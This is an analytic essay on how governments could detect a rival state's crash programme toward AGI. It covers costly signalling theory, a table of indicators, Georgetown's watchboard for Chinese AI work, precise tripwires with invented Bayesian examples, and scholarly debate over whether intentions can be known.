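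Leaders sometimes deliberately make a signal more credible by tying their hands or sinking costs, two methods that *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes. Leaders who tie their hands expose themselves to a later penalty, usually from a domestic audience, if they fail to follow through. Leaders who sink costs commit resources at the start, for example by mobilising troops. In AI, a prime minister would tie their hands by telling voters that the country will have AGI by 2030 and inviting them to judge the government on it. A government would sink costs by spending $40 billion on a closed site for one state laboratory, since it could not recover the money if it cancelled the project a year later.

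In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. The distinction matters to an analyst because sunk money shows how much a government wanted something when it paid, while tied hands change what it will want to do later, since retreat would do it more harm. Many acts do both. A half-built state data centre, for example, is evidence of a past decision and also makes continuing cheaper than starting again elsewhere.

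Later scholars distinguished two more types of cost, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied to AI in a 2023 brief. Instalment costs are paid in the future, while reducible costs are paid at the start but can be offset over time. Most of CSET's examples are reassuring measures, such as accounting for the chips in data centres, but the categories also apply to a race. A secret laboratory's salaries and electricity are instalment costs, so each yearly renewal is new evidence that the government still wants the laboratory. An ordinary data centre is a reducible cost because its owner can rent it out.

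A simple inequality shows why that difference matters. Let *c* be the cost that a government cannot recover. Let *b*ᵣ be the value of the site to a government racing for AGI, and *b*ₙ its value to a government that is not racing, leaving aside any rental income. Building the site distinguishes the two governments only if

*b*ₙ < *c* < *b*ᵣ

Suppose a data centre is worth $60 billion to a government that is racing and $20 billion to one that is not. If it costs $40 billion and can earn nothing, only the racing government will build it. If it can earn $30 billion from customers, the unrecoverable cost drops to $10 billion and either government will build it. A commercial data centre, however large, is therefore good evidence of capability but poor evidence of intent.

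Fearon's theory concerns leaders who want others to believe them, whereas a government running a crash programme may prefer that its rivals never find out. The analyst therefore looks for costs that the programme cannot avoid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which applies the theory to American AI policy, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the standard models assume a state's aims stay fixed, although officials are replaced and individuals change their minds. Even an expensive sign therefore becomes weaker evidence with age, and analysts should review their estimate of intent after any change of leadership.

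### The ladder of signs

The table lists ten signs in rough order of cost. "Human sources" are informants, defectors and officials who talk to journalists. "Interception" means reading or listening to private communications.

| Sign | How to observe it | Meaning if real | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches | Open sources; interception of private remarks | Leaders want AGI and are preparing others for the effort | Appeal to voters or investors |
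| Official plans and their terms | Open sources | Officials have made AGI a goal | Fashionable vocabulary or loose translation |
| Budgets | Open sources; human sources for secret funds | The government is paying for its aim | General support for science or poor regions |
| New agencies or laws | Open sources | The state can now direct developers | Safety regulation |
| Merging of laboratories under the state | Company records; human sources | Leaders prefer a single effort to competition | Rescue of failing firms |
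| Travel limits on researchers | Human sources; published rules | The state is holding on to people it needs for the programme | Fear of losing talent and trade secrets |
| Sudden secrecy in publishing | Publication databases; human sources | Researchers have moved to secret work | Commercial secrecy, retirement or a new job |
| Reserved power and chips | Grid and customs records; human sources | The programme comes before other users | Rationing during a shortage |
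| Integration into military command | Human sources; interception; procurement notices | Leaders plan to use the AI as soon as it works | Routine modernisation |
| Withdrawal from talks | Open sources; diplomats | The government no longer accepts limits on its programme | A quarrel over trade or territory |

The order will differ from country to country. A travel ban poses little risk to a government that already controls its citizens' movements, but it could bring down one that must answer to courts and voters. Withdrawing from talks costs almost no money, but it belongs near the top because the government gives up any limits the talks might have placed on its rival. Governments sometimes walk out for a few weeks as a bargaining tactic, so a tripwire should count only a formal exit or a long absence.

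#### Speeches, plans and terms

Public praise for AI is too common to be informative. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a CSET report (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), cites a Chinese institute's list of 13 occasions between May 2018 and November 2020 on which President Xi Jinping publicly supported AI, or about one every ten weeks. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in 2018, but also held sessions on blockchain in 2019 and quantum computing in 2020. An analyst should therefore compare what leaders say about AI with what they say about other technologies. Private remarks are better evidence, because the speaker is not addressing a rival.

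Analysts who search official plans for particular words can be misled by translation. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, puts "general" before "artificial intelligence". Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and found that the term was consistent with a broad search for more capable AI, which might match human intelligence, fall short of it or exceed it. Always translating the term as "AGI" can make an ordinary research plan look like a bid for human-level machines.

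American documents now pose a similar problem for Chinese analysts. On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but leaves the existing legal definitions alone for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). Some agencies were still writing "AI", and White House initiatives under the new name included a competition for children (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

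If Beijing had a tripwire on the word "superintelligence" in American official documents, the order would have set it off without any change in American aims. Before the order, the word might have been several times more likely to appear in a document about a race for superintelligence than in one about routine software. Once agencies use it for all AI, it is about equally likely to appear in both, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A better tripwire would require the word to appear together with something that renaming can't easily produce, such as a budget for training a model.

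#### Budgets, agencies and laws

A budget is stronger evidence when it names one recipient, runs for several years and pays for something with no other use. A general increase in AI spending meets none of these conditions. Secret funds are harder to follow, and an analyst may have to infer them from purchases.

New rules can look threatening even when their purpose is safety. Fortune (2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an order under which the federal government could vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their public release. The order made participation voluntary and cited national security risks as the reason for the review. An analyst in Beijing might still see a threat in it, because American officials could see new frontier models before anyone abroad. A law that compelled companies to hand over their models, chips or staff would be much better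 evidence of a crash programme. A tripwire on new rules should therefore depend on the powers a government gains, not on how often the rules mention security.

#### Travel limits

China's travel limits on AI researchers show that even a fairly costly signal can be hard to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* said that top researchers had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek. In September, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian article, reported that the limits now also covered the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies.

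The Next Web and InternetUA both relayed Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on anonymous sources, so an analyst should treat the three accounts as one line of evidence.

China's official rules on exit bans provide a second indicator. They took effect on 15 September 2026 and cover threats to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The authorities can stop people who break technology import and export rules from leaving the country. When people who committed offences abroad return, the authorities can also keep them in China for six months to three years. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how China applied the rules only from actual cases.

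A government starting a crash programme would want to keep its best researchers at home. InternetUA also reports that Chinese officials had another reason to worry, because the American company Meta had bought Manus, a Chinese AI firm, for $2 billion. Beijing later made Meta undo the deal. A government that fears its companies will be sold or move abroad would also be expected to limit travel by founders, executives and their families. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and top executives of state companies. The AI limits could therefore be strategic, like those on nuclear scientists, or routine, like those on executives.

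A racing government would also fear emigration, so travel limits on researchers should only slightly raise an analyst's estimate of the probability of a crash programme. A more informative tripwire would be based on what researchers do after losing their passports. If 50 of them from competing companies moved to one state site within six months, fear of foreign takeovers would no longer explain much.

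#### Secrecy in publishing

Analysts can measure secrecy by comparing a researcher's output with their earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same field. Hannas and colleagues list the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research as one sign of advanced AI work.

Research can disappear from public view for ordinary reasons. Hugo de Garis, an early AGI researcher, ran an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in south-eastern China that ended around 2010, apparently because he retired. The project's end could have triggered a tripwire meant to detect secret work. Companies also stop publishing to protect their products. It is more suspicious when researchers at several unconnected institutions stop publishing in the same quarter but keep their jobs.

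#### Reserved resources and military command

Reserving electricity and chips for a state programme is a sign of commitment because other users must go without. Giving priority to the whole industry is a much weaker sign. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*, describes an order that gives data centres priority on federal land and offers financial support for large projects. Both measures help the industry build, but neither gives capacity to a particular government laboratory. An analyst looking for a reservation could start with the users who lost out, since a factory that loses power or a cloud company that never receives its chips has good reason to complain.

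Military use of AI is common, so it is a poor tripwire unless the threshold is high. Patell and Guest note, for example, that the US government awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts show that the military wants AI, but not that anyone has ordered a race to AGI. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose models make it easy to adapt a civilian system for military use, which makes a state's reasons for building one harder to judge.

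Rivals may still read state direction into private work. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program, which found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A good tripwire on military integration would require evidence that the military has something a normal customer lacks, such as an officer with authority over what a laboratory trains next. Public contracts seldom show this, so the evidence would probably have to come from interception or a human source.

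### The Georgetown watchboard

Hannas and colleagues made the most developed public attempt to monitor signs of this kind. Their 2022 report describes a pilot "watchboard" that collects indicators of Chinese work on general AI and alerts analysts to changes. They defined general AI broadly, as software that can function with some autonomy in new situations, and avoided the term AGI because people associate it closely with human intelligence.

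They began with about 30 Chinese organisations working on three routes to general AI: mainstream machine learning; brain-inspired AI, which borrows from the structure of the brain or tries to copy it; and brain-computer interfaces, which connect a living brain to a machine.

#### Data model and lists

The system uses a relational database, with linked tables that record organisations, people and the connections between them. The team started with a set of organisations, then added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found by searching Chinese journals. Analysts can use the database to draw networks by location, co-authorship and citation. Building it took a lot of data cleaning, because names contain errors and one laboratory can appear under several variants of its name.

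Three lists guide the searches:

- The first has 31 general signs, including larger budgets, new buildings, movements of known researchers, secret programmes and "expressions of intent".
- The second has 20 research topics, ranging from the explainability of AI systems to the creation or theft of an "AGI roadmap".
- The third has keywords, most of them in both English and Chinese. The team expected to keep between 100 and 200 terms.

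Software periodically searches the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, and the internet and news services for the keywords. It passes the results to human analysts and can plot how often a topic appears in the news.

The first list mixes signs of capability, such as advances in chips, with expressions of intent and commitments such as budgets. None of the 51 signs on the first two lists has a numerical threshold or a planned response, so they are indicators and not yet tripwires. Hannas and colleagues recognised this. They called progress towards general AI a "well-defined forecasting target" but doubted that anyone could evaluate it objectively and unambiguously.

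The keywords also vary in quality. One entry expands RSI as "relative strength index", a measure used by stock traders, although in AI the abbreviation usually stands for recursive self-improvement, which has its own entry. The Chinese phrase given for "architecture search" uses the word for the architecture of buildings. "Parameter" is too common in technical writing to distinguish much. The list has no entry for "large language model", although the report discusses such models at length. The team treated the lists as drafts, invited experts to improve them and experimented with software that could suggest new terms.

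#### Early results

Hannas and colleagues present Xiamen University as their success. An international survey of AGI projects had dropped the university in 2017, but searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there with unusually many tenured or tenure-track posts. One of its professors had said that the key to AGI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. The university's researchers had also written 93 papers with Tencent researchers and 46 with Huawei researchers.

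The evidence is weaker than the word "success" implies. Many strong Chinese computer science departments would have joint papers with Tencent, whether or not they were working on AGI. The team admitted that it had found no "hot" AGI programme at Xiamen, but thought this made little difference because the university was moving in that direction. The search was useful for discovery, since it led analysts back to a place that an earlier survey had dropped.

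By its own account, the team missed something more important in Wuhan. In mid-2021 it was surprised to find that Wuhan University's School of Information Management ranked second in China for AI papers in the journals it searched, and that the school had ranked first in the same data in 2015. Two other Wuhan universities were also in the top 20.

They had seen a stronger clue a year earlier, in 2020, when they compiled grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation for research combining AI and the brain. The 118 grants in their table, from 2018 and 2019, came to $13.7 million. They had excluded two grants as outliers because of their size, one of $10.2 million and one of $2.8 million. Both went to researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. Together the two were worth almost as much as all the others, and the larger was nearly 90 times the average grant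 in the table.

Hannas and colleagues also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in Wuhan in May 2021. They found the development "impossible to ignore" only when a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city that month. The team already had the data but lacked a threshold for investigating it. A rule that somebody must investigate any grant 20 times the average would have sent an analyst to Wuhan earlier.

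#### What the watchboard could not see

The watchboard depended on public text, so it could find a speech, a grant or a new institute, but not a leader's spoken order, a classified budget or how a laboratory divides its chips between products and research. Its first list includes "black" AI programmes, but a keyword search would find little trace of a well-hidden one. Hannas and colleagues also warned that data might be removed, since a government that learns which sources foreigners rely on can take them offline.

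They estimated that a working version would need 11 people, most of them fluent in Chinese. China's open-source network for scientific and technical intelligence, which has operated since 1958 and concentrates mainly on the United States, employs about 100,000 people, according to the same report. If these figures are right, China has many more people reading American announcements than the United States has reading Chinese ones.

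AI could reduce the work of watching for these tripwires. The American security research group SCSP and its British counterpart CETaS (2025) assessed how well current AI systems can judge geopolitical events and how governments might use them for strategic warning. A language model that reads whole documents could probably tell a children's competition from a military programme when both use the word "superintelligence". It would still depend on what governments publish, unless an agency also gave it secret material.

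### Turning a vague sign into a tripwire

"The state is centralising AI" is too vague to serve as a tripwire. A new office, a merger or a speech about coordination could each seem to confirm it, and hardly anything could refute it. To make it usable, an analyst has to choose an event that two people looking at the same records would count the same way.

The analyst wants to know whether China's leaders have ordered the country's best developers to work as one state programme, but cannot observe such an order directly. One way the leaders could enforce it is by taking control of the companies. Changes of ownership leave records in China's public company register and, for listed companies, in stock-exchange filings. Remler's *Red Lines* assesses seven leading developers, which are a convenient group to count because the list is public and predates the event.

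The threshold has to exclude ordinary state involvement. Chinese state bodies hold small stakes in many technology companies, so a tripwire on any state shareholding would probably trip at once. A threshold of a majority of voting rights would exclude those small stakes, and a majority gives the state control. The state could easily take over one company to rescue it, but two takeovers in the same year would be harder to explain as rescues.

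| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event and threshold | Chinese state bodies gain more than half of the voting rights in at least two of the seven developers |
| Dates | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Source | China's company register, checked monthly, and stock-exchange filings |
| Competing explanation | The state is rescuing companies that have run out of money |
| Check on that explanation | Had the companies missed debt payments or failed to raise money in the previous six months? |
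| Response | Within 30 days, the intelligence chief tells the cabinet where the companies' chips and researchers are going |

An analyst can learn more from a precise event than from a vague statement, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose the chance of a crash programme is 5 per cent at the start. The vague statement would seem true in 90 per cent of cases with a crash programme and 60 per cent of cases without one, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises the estimate only to about 7 per cent. The precise event might occur within the year in 30 per cent of cases with a programme and 2 per cent without, a ratio of 15. If it occurs, the estimate rises to 44 per cent, which is enough to justify urgent investigation, although a crash programme would still be slightly less likely than not.

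If the event doesn't happen, the estimate falls only from 5 per cent to just under 4, because leaders could centralise AI in other ways, such as Party orders, transfers of staff and control over chip deliveries, that wouldn't appear in the company register. A second tripwire could cover staff, and might trip if at least 50 researchers from three or more of the seven developers list the same state institution as their employer within six months. Analysts would check publication records and professional profiles first, and use human sources for researchers who stop publishing.

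Beijing could write an equivalent tripwire for the United States. It might trip if the public federal spending database shows at least $5 billion in one year for a single government-owned laboratory that trains its own frontier models. Contracts with a $200 million ceiling would fall far below that threshold. The money might instead be for a public scientific computing centre, which an analyst could check by finding out whether outside researchers can apply to use it. The tripwire should describe what the laboratory does and leave out the word "superintelligence", which American agencies may now apply to any AI project. The tripwire would miss classified spending, which Beijing would need a human source or an intercepted message to detect.

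## Why signs of intent are harder to read

Two analysts can agree that an intent tripwire has been triggered and still disagree about what the rival government wants. A sign that nearly settles a question about capability may be only weak evidence of intent. The difficulty comes partly from the governments under observation, which may be undecided, divided or dishonest, and partly from the people who interpret the evidence.

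### What one sign can show

A likelihood ratio multiplies odds, not percentages. An analyst converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back.

The following example uses invented figures. Satellite images show a very large cluster of AI chips, and an analyst wants to know whether a rival state could do a record training run this year. A state that could do so would show such a cluster 90 per cent of the time, and a state that could not would show one 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because most of the chips were not yet working. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. If the analyst began at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, the images move the odds to 18 to 1, which is about 95 per cent.

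The same images help much less in judging whether the rival has begun a crash programme. A state with such a programme would again show the cluster 90 per cent of the time, but a state without one would show it 60 per cent of the time, because companies build large clusters to serve customers. The ratio is only 1.5, so a starting probability of 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) rises to about 14 per cent (odds of 1.5 to 9). The result is weak because the ratio is low, not because the starting probability is lower. A ratio of 18 would have raised the same 10 per cent to 67 per cent.

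Now suppose that the country's leading researchers stop publishing. This would happen in only half of crash programmes, but in just 5 per cent of cases where there is no crash programme. The sign is therefore 10 times as likely with a crash programme as without one, and seeing it raises the probability of a crash programme from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. A sign can be absent from many programmes and still be strong evidence when it appears, as long as it seldom appears for other reasons.

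A state that knows foreigners are counting its papers can keep publishing, for example by releasing old work in instalments. The chance of seeing researchers stop publishing during a crash programme might then drop from 50 to 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio would fall to 2, and the same sign would raise the probability of such a programme only to about 18 per cent.

| Sign | Hypothesis | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Before | After |
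|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large cluster | Could do a record training run this year | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 50% | 95% |
| Very large cluster | Has begun a crash programme | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 10% | 14% |
| Researchers stop publishing | Has begun a crash programme | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 10% | 53% |
| The same, when the state keeps papers flowing | Has begun a crash programme | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 10% | 18% |

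Concealment also makes the absence of a warning sign less reassuring. Before the state learned of the tripwire, a steady flow of papers would have lowered the probability of a crash programme from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Afterwards, the same flow lowers it only to 9.5 per cent. Signs of capability, such as the cooling equipment of a gigawatt data centre, would be far harder to hide than a few dozen papers would be to issue.

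Real analysts would also have trouble choosing the figures. They can check their estimates of data centres against sites whose owners publish the details, but nobody has a set of confirmed crash programmes that would show how often researchers stop publishing. The result is sensitive to that guess. If researchers stop publishing in 15 per cent rather than 5 per cent of cases without a crash programme, the ratio drops from 10 to 3.3 and the final probability from 53 per cent to 27 per cent.

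### Undecided and changeable aims

A data centre can be found once it exists, but a government may not yet have decided whether to start a crash programme. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, sorts states' intentions into three types: expansionist, opportunistic and content with the status quo. An opportunistic state wants more power and may have plans for gaining it, but acts only when it expects to lose little by doing so. In AI, such a government might build data centres and ask officials to draft plans, but put off any decision about a crash programme until a laboratory showed that AI could do most AI research. Until then, even a spy in the cabinet could not tell monitors what the government would decide, because it would not have decided.

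Leaders can change their minds in an afternoon, whereas construction took almost eight months even at the Colossus 2 data centre. A month-old estimate of a rival's intent may therefore already be wrong, even though an equally old estimate of its computing capacity is probably still about right. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 International Security policy brief by the political scientist Sebastian Rosato, lists shifts in power and new technology among the causes of changes in intent. A government content with commercial AI might order a crash programme within days if a rival announced that it had automated its research. Satellites would not detect this change because it would require no new building.

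A state's behaviour can also change while its aims stay the same. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*, an exchange of letters by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), critics object to an article that treated China's official statements as evidence of constant intentions. They argue that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its pace of operations and tolerance of risk have risen with its capabilities. An analyst of AI could make the same mistake with a stated aim such as leading the world by 2030, because the same aim matters more when the state has the chips to pursue it.

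### Divided governments

A government's intentions can be hard to read because its leaders may disagree. Yarhi-Milo describes such a disagreement in the United States under President Jimmy Carter. In 1978, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski saw Soviet intervention in Africa as part of a larger design and wanted a tougher policy. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was merely exploiting opportunities and worried that the administration was abandoning its earlier approach. Carter wavered between the two views. Even with every memo from one of these advisers, a Soviet analyst could have confidently misjudged American policy.

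A state's AI policy can be just as divided. The commerce ministry might want to sell chips abroad, the defence ministry to keep them for military use, and the science ministry to give them to universities. Each would produce genuine documents that supported a different estimate of intent. Intercepting more of them would not show which estimate was right unless the analyst also knew whose approval was needed to move money, chips and researchers.

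### Reasons to misrepresent

Leaders who have settled on an aim may not admit it. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational leaders ever fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting costs each $20. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it will win, however, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could avoid this mistake by sharing what they know, but each wants a good bargain, so each has a reason to bluff or conceal.

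Fearon then lets one state announce what it would fight for before the other decides how much to take. If a tough announcement made the other state take less, every state would make one, however weak its resolve, so the listener would learn nothing from it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

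A government that had begun a crash AI programme might call it commercial to avoid export controls or the sabotage threatened under MAIM. Governments might also hint at secret projects they did not have, to win concessions. Statements such as "we only want better public services" and "we will lead the world" would then be about as likely whether or not a crash programme existed (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

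Promises of restraint are especially hard to judge when power is shifting. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because opposition could stop its rise, and that it may behave quite differently later. A rising state's threats are more believable, since it will become more willing to carry them out as it grows stronger. By this logic, if a country that trails in AI supports a worldwide limit on training runs, its support is only weak evidence of peaceful aims. It may sincerely want the limit, or it may want the leader to wait while it catches up.

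States misrepresent their capabilities too. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon notes that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake. They would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. However, outsiders can test some claims about AI capability by running a published model or measuring a site's cooling equipment, and they have no comparable test for a state's aims.

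*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. It argues that hidden information could contribute to a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the inability to make a binding bargain would contribute more. If that is right, better evidence about a rival's present aims would remove only part of the danger, because a state could still fear what the rival would do once it had superintelligence.

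### Acts with several purposes

The same act can serve commerce, science and war, which is why the example above gave a state without a crash programme a 60 per cent chance of having a very large cluster. Yoder describes a similar problem in the South China Sea. China may want to control those waters for their natural resources, regional military power, influence over shipping or national identity. The United States cares much more about some of these motives than others, but all of them could produce the same behaviour. An observer has to work out both what China wants on each issue and how much it values that issue relative to the others, which Yoder likens to solving an algebraic expression with several undefined variables.

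General-purpose AI models make signs of intent even harder to read, because a developer may not have to choose between civilian and military uses until after the training run. A government with a military aim can also truthfully point to a model's commercial uses, so catching it in a lie would be difficult.

Yoder gives the example of Nazi Germany, which exploited this kind of ambiguity in the 1930s by presenting its aggression as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans and hiding its wider ambitions. That explanation fitted the annexation of Austria and the demand for the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, but not the occupation of the rest of the country in March 1939. The equivalent evidence in AI would be an act that the commercial explanation could not account for, such as taking chips from paying customers.

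### What observers notice

Analysts and leaders also project their own beliefs and aims onto a rival when they interpret the evidence. An official who thinks superintelligence would decide the contest between great powers may assume that the rival's leaders agree, and see every data centre as part of a race to build it. One who regards AI as an ordinary industry may see the same buildings as business investments.

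Yarhi-Milo studied how observers choose their evidence in three cases: American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency, American views of it during Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials. She compared three explanations of how observers infer a rival's aims: from its actions that involved sacrifice or risk, from changes in its armed forces, or from whatever the observers' own expectations and jobs led them to notice. For each case, she checked whether estimates of intent changed when the rival's arms or actions did, and what reasons the observers gave.

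The third explanation, which Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention, fitted best. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, meaning anything personal, concrete and emotional. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain described him as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Carter came to see the Soviet Union as expansionist after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, partly because the invasion contradicted the understanding he thought he had reached with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier. Vance considered the invasion an aberration.

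Personal impressions could also lead to more trust. Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. By mid-1988 Reagan believed that Soviet aims had changed, partly because Soviet troops had begun to withdraw from Afghanistan that spring. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had less contact with Gorbachev, was not persuaded by either the withdrawal or a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles. An act can thus qualify as a costly signal under Fearon's theory and still fail to convince someone who expects the worst.

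George Tenet, a former US intelligence chief whom Yarhi-Milo quotes, said intelligence was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". In the late 1970s, American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was opportunistic or expansionist, but all of them based their answers mainly on Soviet military strength. During the 1980s they overestimated Soviet forces, which contributed to their overstating Soviet hostility. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had. In April 1938 Britain's Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they used such estimates to judge when Germany might choose to fight.

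Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether the observers were right about their adversaries' intentions. She studied only observers who worked for Western democracies, because other states' archives were inadequate for the study, so the findings may not describe officials in Beijing. In Britain, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, which may partly explain why the Chiefs of Staff concentrated on weapons.

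If the pattern holds for AI, intelligence agencies will tend to infer intent from chips and megawatts, while presidents will trust their impressions from summits. The two groups may not correct each other. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled deferring to Carter on how Brezhnev was likely to behave because Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not.

Agencies can also reason in a circle. Yarhi-Milo found that American estimates of Soviet capabilities rested on assumptions about Soviet intentions, and that analysts then used those estimates to predict intentions. In AI, an analyst who believes that China is racing might assume that it has hidden data centres, add them to the estimate of its computing power and cite the higher total as evidence of a race. To avoid this, agencies could require every capability estimate to list its assumptions about intent and, when judging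 intent, exclude any site that analysts have assumed but not observed.

### Whether intentions can be known

Some scholars think better methods cannot solve the problem. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. In his policy brief, Rosato points out that even in democracies only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Knowing a state's goals would not be enough to infer its intentions either, since a state that wants only security might seek it through peace or by eliminating its rivals. Behaviour is also ambiguous. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, for example, states could not agree on which weapons were defensive.

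Rosato extended the argument in a 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. He claims that even states with a reputation for mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions. In one chapter, *Against Optimism*, he also rejects the idea that several weak clues can add up to a reliable guide. If he is right, adding more intent tripwires would not make a government confident about its rival's intentions.

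The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd were among those who replied to Rosato's article in a published correspondence, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015). Both had argued earlier that a state can reveal its aims through acts that require sacrifice. Glaser's examples include cutting military forces or buying mainly defensive weapons, which would hamper an expansionist state more than a peaceful one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

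In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe Kydd's model as a game in which two states choose twice whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation, while a hostile state prefers exploiting the other.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
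| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round has smaller stakes, with payoffs equal to those in the table multiplied by *α*. If the stakes are too small, a hostile state will cooperate to exploit its rival in the second round. If they are too large, even a benign state will be afraid to cooperate. At intermediate stakes, only benign states cooperate, so the first move reveals each state's type.

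The payoffs show how wide that middle range is. Let *t* be the chance that the other state is benign, and suppose that it is below one half. A hostile state expects 2*αt* from defecting at once. Imitating a benign state would bring it *α*(2*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* in the second, so it prefers to defect at once if *α* is greater than 2*t*. A benign state expects *α*(3*t* − 1) + 2*t* from cooperating and *αt* from defecting. The first move therefore separates the two types when

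2*t* < *α* < 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the other state is benign, the first-round stakes must be between 40 and 67 per cent of those in the second. If the chance is 5 per cent, the range is only 10 to 11 per cent. Some range always exists, as Kydd argued against the pessimists, but it is very narrow when distrust is high. A state that misjudged how much its rival distrusted it could easily miss the range.

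Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory with human players. As it predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicted, and low initial trust was a serious obstacle. Players remained considerably uncertain even after the most credible signals. The results support Kydd's account of how costly acts convey information and Rosato's of how much doubt remains.

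AI is a hard case for optimists about reassurance because Kydd's basic model leaves out shifts in power. A state that expects to have far more capable AI in two years has more to gain from appearing cooperative now. Yoder considers such shifts a serious barrier but concludes that reassurance is still possible under some conditions.

A warning system does not need the confidence that Rosato says is unattainable. In the invented example, the researchers' silence raised the probability of a crash programme from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. That would justify moving satellites and interviewing defectors, but not sabotage. Rosato's objection is therefore strongest against intent tripwires tied to severe responses, and much weaker against those that only start an investigation.

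### AI capability is hard to count too

Tenet recalled that from the mid-1960s American agencies knew roughly how many combat aircraft and warheads the Soviet Union had and where they were. AI analysts can locate many data centres, but the number of chips in them is only a rough guide to what a programme can do, because of better algorithms and unreleased models. Capability tripwires therefore have a smaller advantage over intent tripwires in AI than they had in the nuclear competition.

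The size of the advantage depends on which capability the tripwire measures. The ratio of 18 for a very large cluster applied to a record training run, which depends mostly on hardware. Suppose instead that the tripwire measured whether the rival could automate most of its AI research within a year. A state that could do so might show the cluster 90 per cent of the time, but a state that couldn't might still show it as much as 45 per cent of the time, because it could have the chips without the necessary methods. On these invented numbers the ratio would be 2, and a starting probability of 50 per cent would rise only to 67 per cent. The researchers' silence, with its ratio of 10, would then be much stronger evidence of intent than the cluster was of capability, at least until the state learned that foreigners were counting its papers.

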